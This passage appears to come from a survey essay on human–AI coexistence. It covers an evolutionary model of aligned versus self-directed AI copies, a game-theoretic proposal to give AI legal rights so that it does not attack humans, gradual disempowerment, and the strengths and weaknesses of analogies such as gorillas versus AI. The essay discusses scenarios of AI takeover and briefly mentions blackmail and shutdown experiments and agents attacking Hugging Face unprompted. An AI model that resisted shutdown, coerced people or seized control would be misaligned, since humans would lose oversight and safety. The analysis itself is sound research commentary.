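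### When dependence favours helpful behaviour

Horses depended on people far more than people depended on horses. Butler expected the opposite arrangement with machines in 1863, when he wrote that they would treat people kindly because they needed them. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used a mathematical model to ask when this would be true. In the model, families of AI systems differ in how they behave, and those whose behaviour leads to more copies become more common, without any system reasoning about people or deciding to cooperate.

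A family consists of copies that share the same design and infrastructure, such as the many running copies of one company's model. In each generation, which lasts from a few months to a year, every copy either uses some of its resources to provide a service to people, which makes it aligned, or uses all of them to make more copies, which makes it self-directed. "Aligned" describes only a copy's behaviour, whatever its goals are.

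In most generations the self-directed copies multiply faster than the aligned ones. Occasionally a failure, such as a flaw in the shared software or a loss of power, hits the whole family at once. The family then continues only through the copies that people restore and any that it can restore itself. If people mostly restore the copies that helped them, aligned behaviour works like insurance, because aligned copies multiply more slowly in normal times but are more likely to be restored after a disaster.

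| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| f | Share of a family's copies that behave in the aligned way |
| c | Share of its resources that an aligned copy spends on people |
| p | Chance of a shared failure in each generation |
| s | Chance that people restore an aligned copy after a failure (they restore a self-directed one with chance 1 − s) |
| r | 2s − 1, the difference between those two chances |
| h_H | New copies that follow from each copy people restore |
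| h_A | New copies per existing copy that the family produces after a failure without human help |
| m | New copies that each self-directed copy pays for in a normal generation |

The family's long-run growth rate is

I(f) = p ln[(1 − s)h_H + h_A + f·r·h_H] + (1 − p) ln[m(1 − fc)].

The first part describes generations with a failure, and the second describes normal ones. Lo and Zhao use logarithms because growth multiplies from one generation to the next. A family that shrinks to a tenth of its size has to grow tenfold to recover, and one that falls to zero can never recover. A mixture of aligned and self-directed copies can therefore do better over time than either kind alone.

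The share of aligned copies that gives the fastest growth is

f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/r,

or zero if this comes out negative, and one if it comes out above one. The first term is the value of the insurance, which rises when failures are common and helping people costs little. The second subtracts for mistakes, because people restore some self-directed copies too. The third subtracts for self-reliance, since a family that can recover alone has less need of human help. Selection favours some aligned behaviour only if the first term is larger than the other two together.

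This condition gives two thresholds. The first is the accuracy with which people must direct their help:

s > s_min = [(1 − p)c(1 + h_A/h_H) + p] / [(1 − p)c + 2p].

The second is a limit on how well the AI family can recover by itself, compared with how well people can restore it:

h_A/h_H < h_max = rp/[(1 − p)c] − (1 − s).

Suppose each generation has a 2% chance of a shared failure, and an aligned copy spends 10% of its resources on people. Even if people never restored the wrong copy, aligned behaviour would disappear once the family's own capacity for recovery reached about 20% of the human capacity. If people restored copies without regard to behaviour (s = 1/2), aligned behaviour would disappear however much the AI systems depended on people, because self-directed copies would get the same help without having to spend anything on people.

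Aligned behaviour can also survive without being enough to keep people alive. Lo and Zhao assume that aligned activity raises the growth rate of the human population by an amount β₊ per unit of activity, and that self-directed activity lowers it by β₋. Both effects grow as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. Without AI, the human population would grow at the rate γ_H, and Λ∞ is the limit that AI's influence approaches as AI comes to outnumber people. The aligned share people need is then

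f_req = (β₋ − γ_H/Λ∞)/(β₊ + β₋).

If f*, the aligned share that selection settles on, is below the required share f_req, and the AI population can outgrow the human one without human help, the human population eventually falls towards zero. The two shares differ because they depend on different costs and benefits. Selection favours whatever aligned share is best for the growth of the AI family, so harm to people affects f* only if it changes how many copies they restore.

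Suppose the failure rate and cost stay the same, the family's own capacity for recovery is 5% of the human capacity, and aligned activity does people nine times as much good as the same amount of self-directed activity does harm. If AI's influence can grow without limit, people then need an aligned share of at least 10%.

| Accuracy of human help (s) | Aligned share that selection favours | Enough for people? |
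|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0% | No |
| 90% | 1.6% | No |
| 92% | 4.8% | No |
| 95% | 9.1% | No |
| 97% | 11.7% | Yes |
| 100% | 15.1% | Yes |

Aligned behaviour first appears when people restore about 89% of aligned copies and only 11% of the others. But the human population survives only if people raise that share of aligned copies to about 96%. Between 89% and 96%, some AI systems keep helping people while the human population dies out.

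Total dependence changes this result. A family that could not restore any copies by itself could not drive the human population to zero, because fewer people would mean less help after the next failure, and the AI population would shrink too. This is the part of the model closest to Butler's idea. But the protection is unlikely to last if AI systems can invest in their own recovery. Lo and Zhao find that once this investment becomes more productive than earning human help, selection eliminates aligned behaviour altogether instead of reducing it gradually.

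Human selfishness could also remove the protection. Checking which AI systems behaved well takes effort, but everyone enjoys the benefits. In the model, people who leave the checking to others have more children, so careful checking disappears unless those who do it get enough of the benefit themselves. Real societies can pay inspectors from taxes, which the model leaves out.

Rewards in normal times work better than help after a disaster. Let B be the reward to a copy that people choose to support, as a share of what it would earn anyway. If rB is at least c, the expected extra reward covers the cost of helping people, and selection favours fully aligned behaviour even if failures are rare. In a test with hundreds of thousands of random combinations of parameter values, the aligned share was high enough for people in 2.4% of cases without such rewards, and in 36.4% with a reward of 20%.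 Lo and Zhao chose the parameter ranges for illustration, so they warn that these percentages are not probabilities of survival.

Lo and Zhao do not test the model against the behaviour of real AI systems. They have no record of shared failures from which to estimate p, and they assume the effects of AI on human population growth. They also assume that copies in the same family choose independently. If all the copies acted together, the family could not mix the two kinds of behaviour as insurance, and selection would favour either full alignment or none. In most calculations the AI population adopts the best share immediately, but real selection could take many human generations.

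Another problem is that companies restore a failed AI system because customers pay for it, not because it was kind to people. This counts as accurate help only if customers pay for what benefits people in general, and they often pay for things that harm others. The model's most reliable lesson is therefore that dependence on humans gives helpful AI systems no advantage over unhelpful ones if both receive the same support.

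### Law, property and many competing AIs

Human societies rely on contracts, courts and property rather than gratitude to let strangers with conflicting aims trade without fighting. Matthew Barnett has argued that AI systems with unusual goals could live within the same institutions by working, owning property and settling disputes in court. If the law let them do so, he says, they would have less reason to rebel.

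Salib and Goldstein turn this idea into a legal proposal. Under present law an AI system is its owner's property, and the owner may switch it off or retrain it for having the wrong goals. A capable system would therefore have reason to resist, and people would have reason to strike first. They model this as a game. If one side attacks and the other does not, the attacker gets 5,000 and the victim gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000, and if neither does, each gets 3,000. Both sides do better under peace than under mutual attack, but each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does.

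Salib and Goldstein propose that AI systems should have the right to make ordinary contracts, own property and sue for damage. A contract not to attack would not help, because a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it. Under an ordinary contract, an AI could, for example, design a vaccine in return for computing time. They value each such exchange at 3 for each side, so after 1,667 exchanges each side has gained more than the 5,000 it would gain from a successful attack. They compare the arrangement to cleaner fish, which swim safely into the mouths of predators to eat debris from their teeth. The predator could swallow the cleaner but does better by letting it come back, as long as it cannot clean its own teeth.

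The calculation treats an exchange far in the future as being as valuable as one today. Salib and Goldstein are too optimistic when they write that discounting the future would generally mean only that more exchanges were necessary. If each exchange counts for a fraction d of the one before it, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − d), which is more than 5,000 only if d is above 0.9994. If there is more than a 0.06% chance that trade will end before the next exchange, no number of exchanges is enough. With one exchange a week, that is a chance of about 3% a year. Larger exchanges would make peace easier to sustain, but trade also makes the world richer and so increases what an attacker could seize.

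Even in the improved game, mutual attack remains a stable outcome, because a side that expects an attack does best by attacking too. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this and think that granting AIs rights would help by showing that people intend to cooperate. Some evidence suggests that trade reduces hostility between groups of people. They cite a randomised experiment in which Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. This result may not carry over to humans and advanced AI, because neither group in the experiment could do all of the other's work.

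Peace can make sense for both sides even when one is much stronger, but the weaker side gets worse terms. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can then expect 40% from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each more than that. If the AI had a 95% chance of winning, it could expect 76%, and people could keep no more than 24% by agreement. If war destroyed only 1% and the AI was almost certain to win, people could keep only about 1%. That might be enough for a comfortable life, but people would have little control over anything else.

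Salib and Goldstein accept that legal rights would not restrain an AI that could defeat people with almost no loss to itself and had no use for human work. They expect rights to make a difference only for systems strong enough to threaten people but too weak to defeat them easily. Such a system might use its earnings to become stronger, so Salib and Goldstein would deny it any right to copy itself, improve itself or keep its abilities secret. They would let it keep its other rights only if it did not use its wealth to increase its power to harm people. These rules are sensible, but people would have to remain able to enforce them.

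Having many AI systems might help enforce human property rights. If one AI system seized what belonged to people, another that owned property might defend the human owners for fear of being next, much as a company may support a rival's patent rights because it holds patents too. This works only if the AI systems think the same rule protects both humans and AI systems, but they might find it easy to agree on a rule that protected every owner except humans.

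The Cherokee, whose land lay in the southeastern United States, had treaties with the federal government, a written constitution and their own newspaper. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that the state of Georgia had no authority over their territory. Troops still drove most of them out in 1838, though many white Americans objected. Property law went on protecting white landowners, so a legal system can survive while the stronger group dispossesses a weaker one.

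### Gradual loss of influence

Coexistence could also fail without an attack or a broken law. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people to function. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI systems take over these roles one at a time, each replacement may look sensible, but the pressure on institutions to serve people weakens.

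Legal rights do not fully answer this argument, because people might keep all of them and still lose influence. Citizens could still vote, but their votes might change very little if AI systems wrote the policies, ran the ministries and produced most of the news. Shareholders could still own companies whose decisions they no longer understood. People could try to use politics to correct the economy, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that wealth also shapes politics and culture, so a loss of influence in one area can cause further losses in the others.

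Competition between companies and between countries makes this process hard to stop. Training each AI system to obey its owner would not be enough to prevent it, because the process does not require any system to want power. A worker replaced by an AI loses the ability to strike even if the AI is perfectly obedient.

The argument may overstate how much people's welfare depends on their usefulness. Wealthy countries spend heavily on pensioners and on people too ill to work. But pensioners have votes, savings and working relatives, and no country has tried to support nearly its whole population this way while machines did the work and collected the taxes. Children cannot vote or strike, but most adults look after them out of love. That is some reason to care about the goals of AI systems as well as about institutions.

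States with large oil revenues are the closest existing case, since their governments can pay for themselves without taxing many workers. Citizens of Qatar pay no income tax and receive generous benefits, but they have little say in how their country is run. Norway also became rich from oil, but its citizens kept control of the government and the money. It was already a well-established democracy when oil companies made their first big discovery there in 1969. If the comparison holds, people would do better to settle who owns the income from AI and who can vote on its use while governments still depend on their work and taxes.

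## Which comparisons count as evidence

Writers have compared people's future with AI to the fate of gorillas, ants, Neanderthals, horses, the Cherokee and the citizens of oil states. These groups fared very differently, so anyone who argues from one case needs a reason to think AI would resemble it more than the others. Philosophers of science have long studied how to judge such arguments, mostly using examples unrelated to AI.

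### How an analogy supports a conclusion

An argument from analogy starts with a known case, the source, and draws a conclusion about a less familiar one, the target. In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed setting out the two side by side. *Analogy in the natural sciences* (Bartha, 2015) repeats her simplest example, the question of whether there are humans on the Moon. Hesse called the known similarities the positive analogy, such as the fact that the Earth and the Moon are both round. The negative analogy is the known differences, such as the Earth having an atmosphere and the Moon having none. The neutral analogy is the features of the source that nobody has yet checked in the target, which in this example include the presence of humans.

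Humans need air, so the missing atmosphere is enough to defeat the argument. The shared roundness doesn't help, because being round has nothing to do with having inhabitants. Counting similarities would miss this. In the nineteenth century John Stuart Mill suggested that if two things agree in nine out of ten known properties, there is a 90% chance that they will agree in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), also by Bartha, explains that this fails because nobody knows what counts as a single property, so the ratio depends on how finely someone divides the list. People also tend to list whichever similarities or differences support their view of the comparison.

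Bartha replaces counting similarities with two requirements. First, in the source, the shared features must be clearly connected to the feature someone hopes to find in the target. Second, there must be reason to think the same connection could hold in the target, and no known difference that would prevent it.

A discovery from 1934 meets both requirements. The pharmacologist Schaumann was testing compounds that might relieve spasms and were chemically similar in structure to morphine. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, which researchers had previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that meperidine would also relieve pain. A drug's structure has a lot to do with its effects, and he knew of nothing about meperidine that would stop it from relieving pain as morphine does. Tests on animals and then on people confirmed his guess.

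Bartha distinguishes between showing that an idea deserves investigation and showing that it is probably true, and an analogy can do the first on quite weak evidence. An analogy also adds few new facts. Someone who already knew what humans had done to gorillas learns nothing more about either species from Russell's comparison, though it may prompt them to give AI takeover a higher starting probability.

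### The gorilla comparison in a table

Hesse's method gives the following table for gorillas and AI. The "stronger party" is humans in the second column and a superintelligence in the third.

| Feature | Humans and gorillas | AI and humans | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger party is far better at planning and technology | Yes | Yes, by definition | Shared |
| Stronger party has a large stock of accumulated knowledge | Yes | Yes | Shared |
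| Weaker party shaped the stronger one's goals | No | Yes, at least partly | Different |
| Stronger party started out dependent on the weaker one | No | Yes | Different |
| The two can discuss and make agreements | No | Yes | Different |
| Stronger party wants things the weaker one needs | Yes | ? | Unknown |
| Stronger party can cooperate on projects for years | Yes | ? | Unknown |
| Stronger party controls the weaker one's fate | Yes | ? | The conclusion |

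The comparison meets Bartha's first requirement reasonably well. Technology, accumulated knowledge and cooperation gave humans power over gorillas, though nobody can say how much each contributed. The second requirement is harder to meet, because the link between these advantages and power might not hold for AI. Training could leave an AI with no wish to take control, and its early dependence on people could give them time to notice a problem and fix it. Nobody knows whether either would be enough. The comparison therefore gives people good reason to study the danger but doesn't help much in estimating its size.

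Research can gradually settle the unknown rows, though not always in the comparison's favour. Niels Bohr's model of the atom, an example in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, matched hydrogen atoms well but failed for atoms with more than one electron. The gorilla comparison might likewise fit some AI systems and not others. It fits present systems badly because they depend on people for electricity and repairs, and would fit better if that dependence ended.

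Russell himself once worked on what would make an analogy conclusive. In 1987 he and Todd Davies proposed that an analogy is logically valid if people know every factor that determines the answer, and the two cases match on all of them. In symbols,

Q = F(P₁, P₂, …, Pₘ),

where Q is the answer and the P's are the factors. If a used car's value depends only on its year, make, mileage, condition, colour and accident history, then two cars that match on all six must be worth the same. It doesn't matter if some of the six turn out to be irrelevant. For the gorilla comparison, Q would be which party ends up in control. Nobody has a complete list of the factors that determine this, and the table already contains three differences that might be on it.

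A long list of differences does not refute a comparison, because a difference matters only if it affects the inference drawn from the comparison. Bartha gives an example from British law. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer responsible after a woman fell ill from ginger beer with a dead snail in the bottle, partly because she could not have examined the contents. Judges later applied the same principle to engineers whose careless repair had caused a lift to collapse. But a court refused to apply it when a faulty crane injured a workman, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about the fault. A crane is much more like a lift than a bottle of ginger beer is, but the difference that affected the court's reasoning was the workman's chance to examine the crane.

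The fact that AI systems did not evolve is a serious objection to the claim that they would want to dominate others for its own sake, but it hardly counts against the claim that they could outwit people if they tried. A critic who says "AI is not a gorilla" has to explain which conclusion this undermines.

### Barnett's criticism

Barnett (2024), in *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*, argued that people constantly mistake analogies for arguments about AI, and that writers often intend this. An analogy can explain a new idea, evoke a picture, or serve as an example in a reference class, which is a set of past cases used to estimate how likely an outcome is. In his view, the first two uses are generally bad as arguments, and even a reference class is weak evidence until someone has looked for all the relevant cases, including counterexamples.

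Barnett objected mainly that people choose their comparisons selectively. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra had told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that developing AI was like raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, an animal that may be charming when young but could tear off its owner's face as an adult. Barnett asked why she had chosen a chimpanzee when a golden retriever would have been "equally valid". He accepted that the chimpanzee shows how a friendly AI could turn out to be dangerous, but saw no reason to think it shows how likely this is.

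The criticism is fair, but the retriever is a selective choice too. People have domesticated only a few dozen of the many thousands of species of birds and mammals, usually over a very long time. On the other hand, AI companies select their systems for good behaviour, much as breeders select dogs, whereas nobody has bred chimpanzees to be gentle. These facts about domestication and training are real reasons to prefer one comparison to the other, but someone could state them without mentioning either animal.

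David Manheim, replying to Barnett, objected that forecasts without analogies also rest on intuition. Barnett had called his expectations a "straightforward extrapolation" of current trends, with AI systems "born directly into our society" and filling roles much like those of humans. Manheim answered that nobody can observe these future systems, and that Barnett had not explained how he got from present trends to his conclusion. An explicit analogy at least lets readers see which case the writer has in mind. Another critic pointed out that Barnett's description makes readers think of children. Barnett had labelled it a picture and not an argument, but it shows how hard it is to describe an unfamiliar technology without borrowing from something familiar.

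Manheim's reply is most convincing for systems far more capable than today's. Researchers can test existing systems directly, as they did in the blackmail and shutdown experiments, and the results are better evidence about those systems than any comparison with animals.

Chris Leong, another commenter, thought that most people need something concrete, and suggested presenting comparisons in pairs. A writer would give one comparison, then a plausible rival, and explain why the first fits better or where AI falls between them. He thought Cotra's interview came close to this, because Wiblin also brought up people who see AI as a tool like Google Maps. Barnett replied that few well-informed optimists think of advanced AI that way. Leong's suggestion is good, but it works only if the writer picks a rival that opponents would defend.

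### Six rival comparisons

If AI is like a pet, it should stay friendly and under its owner's control. But a badly bred dog, like one of Belyaev's foxes, cannot stop its breeder from correcting the breeding mistake. Dogs could even support the gorilla comparison, since they are another case in which the more intelligent species is in charge.

If AI is like a wild animal that people have raised, it may behave well for years and then do sudden harm once it is strong enough. In 2009 a chimpanzee called Travis, who had grown up in a family home in Connecticut, severely mauled a friend of his owner. Carlsmith discusses the related case of Timothy Treadwell, who spent thirteen summers among grizzly bears in Alaska and filmed himself petting them. In 2003 a bear killed him and his girlfriend. A man who helped clear the site thought Treadwell had behaved as if the bears were people in bear costumes.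 Carlsmith writes that AI systems, by contrast, will be wearing human costumes, because developers train them to seem human. These stories are a sensible warning against trusting charm, but they don't show how often such trust goes wrong, because uneventful years rarely make the news.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, suggested a more hopeful comparison at a Las Vegas conference in August 2025. He said the only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. He proposed giving AI something like maternal instincts but admitted he did not know how. He expected that an AI that cared about people would not want to stop caring, since it would not want them to die. If so, an AI's tendency to protect its own goals, which worries many writers, would help people.

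The comparison with a mother and baby is strongest as a reminder that greater ability can go together with devotion. But "controlling" overstates what babies do. A baby can make its mother get up at night, but she decides where it lives and what it eats, and it cannot overrule her when she is wrong. Babies also grow up and start making their own decisions. People in the future Hinton describes might never do so, and they would still be disempowered however well the AI looked after them.

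Corporations are a less dramatic comparison. Cotra observed that they consist of people but often pursue something quite different from an average of what those people want. If AI is similar, we should expect it to be useful, sometimes harmful and hard to regulate, but mostly subject to law. But it can take a long time to bring a corporation under legal control. The East India Company governed much of India with its own army until the British government took over in 1858.

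Russell has said that developing AI is "sort of like" inviting a superior alien species to be our slaves forever. The comparison suggests that people should expect AI to have strange goals and be careful. But nobody has met any aliens, so it provides no cases for estimating a probability. People draw on films instead, and many of those are about invasions. *Arrival*, which Carlsmith recommends, leaves a very different impression because its scientists patiently learn to communicate with the aliens.

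Finally, if AI is an ordinary tool, it may break or cause accidents, but it will not try to take over. Cotra objected that engineers wrote the code for Google Maps, whereas developers train AI systems. The tool comparison suits a program that answers a question and stops, but it is a rather poor fit for the agents that attacked Hugging Face without being asked to.

### Counting the cases

A small tally records whether, in each case, the party in the human position kept control of the party in AI's position. The overall answer depends heavily on which cases someone includes, and some of the entries are debatable.

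| In the human position | In AI's position | More capable overall? | Shaped by the party in the human position? | Control kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gorillas | Humans | Yes | No | No |
| Neanderthals | Modern humans | Unknown | No | No |
| Australians | Cane toads | No | No | No |
| Chimpanzee owners | Chimpanzees raised at home | No | Only by upbringing | No |
| Dog owners | Dogs | No | Yes | Yes |
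| Governments | Corporations | In some ways | Yes | Mostly |
| Tool users | Ordinary tools | No | Yes | Yes |
| Babies | Mothers | Yes | No | Yes, according to Hinton |

A simple formula, Laplace's rule of succession, turns such counts into estimates. It starts from even odds and adjusts them as cases accumulate. If the outcome occurred in s out of n cases, the estimated chance that it will occur in the next one is

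(s + 1)/(n + 2).

| Cases counted | Control kept | Estimated chance of keeping control |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | 4 of 8 | 50% |
| Only those with another species or human population in AI's position | 1 of 5 | 29% |
| Only those clearly shaped by the party in the human position | 3 of 3 | 80% |
| Only those clearly more capable overall | 1 of 2 | 50% |
| Only those both clearly shaped and clearly more capable | 0 of 0 | 50% |

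None of these percentages is a serious forecast. Someone who thinks that babies do not really control their mothers could change one entry and lower the estimate for more capable parties from 50% to 25%. Someone else could list a hundred kitchen appliances as separate tools and raise the 80% to 99%. Mill's rule failed for the same reason, though it involved counting properties rather than cases.

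A superintelligence would belong in the last row, which has no cases, so the 50% there is just the formula's starting assumption. Critics complain that people who worry about AI dismiss every reassuring precedent by insisting that AI is different, so no historical evidence could change their minds. The complaint is partly fair, and anyone who rejects dogs and tools as precedents should be equally ready to reject gorillas. But rejecting all of them does not show that AI is safe. Tools have a good record partly because they were never more capable than the people using them.

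It is better to ask narrower questions for which relevant cases exist. Researchers can count how often training leaves a fault that testing misses, or how often governments have restricted a profitable technology before it caused a disaster. They must still judge which cases to include, but these counts are much more relevant to the decisions people will face.

### Whether comparisons change people's minds

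Comparisons might influence policy even when they are poor evidence. In a 2023 literature review, *AI is Like…*, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI and grouped them by whether they describe what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what it is used for, or what effects it has. He argued that policymakers cannot avoid metaphors but should examine the assumptions that come with them. A legislator who thinks of AI as a product will probably think first of safety standards and liability, while one who thinks of it as a nuclear weapon may want inspections and treaties. The review does not measure how much these analogies affect decisions.

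Evidence from other subjects on whether metaphors influence opinion is mixed. In 2011 the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky had people read about crime in an imaginary city. Those who read that crime was a beast were more likely to favour catching and punishing criminals, and less likely to favour social reform, than those who read that it was a virus. Gerard Steen and colleagues ran similar experiments in 2014 and found no such effect. The claim in *From tools to thieves* (2025) that decades of research demonstrate the unconscious influence of metaphors is too confident. *From tools to thieves* uses metaphors to find out what the public already thinks of AI. If someone calls AI a thief, the word may reveal a fear of losing work that the metaphor did not cause.

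No published experiment appears to have tested directly whether comparing AI to a more capable species changes people's estimates of the risk. The closest is Grace and Nathan Young's survey of the American public, *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024). They showed people arguments from AI Impacts' list and asked how compelling the arguments were and how likely an AI catastrophe was. All the arguments, including a control, got similar average ratings. The arguments that raised people's estimates most were about ordinary human processes getting out of control, such as people building catastrophic tools or AI developing too fast. The second species argument ranked below these, in a group about dangerous new agents, and an appeal to expert opinion ranked last.

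Grace and Young called the survey casual and its results "very confusing", so the ranking of the arguments may not mean much. The survey also could not isolate the effect of the comparison with other species, because *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* presents it with an explanation of human dominance, and people may have responded to that explanation.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) has a design that would suit a direct test of the gorilla comparison. Its participants answered questions before and after reading articles that described an AI system in either human-like or neutral language. Another group read articles about severe, large-scale dangers from AI, to check whether a single reading session could change anyone's views at all. Researchers could use this design to give one group Russell's argument with the gorillas and another group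 the same argument without them.
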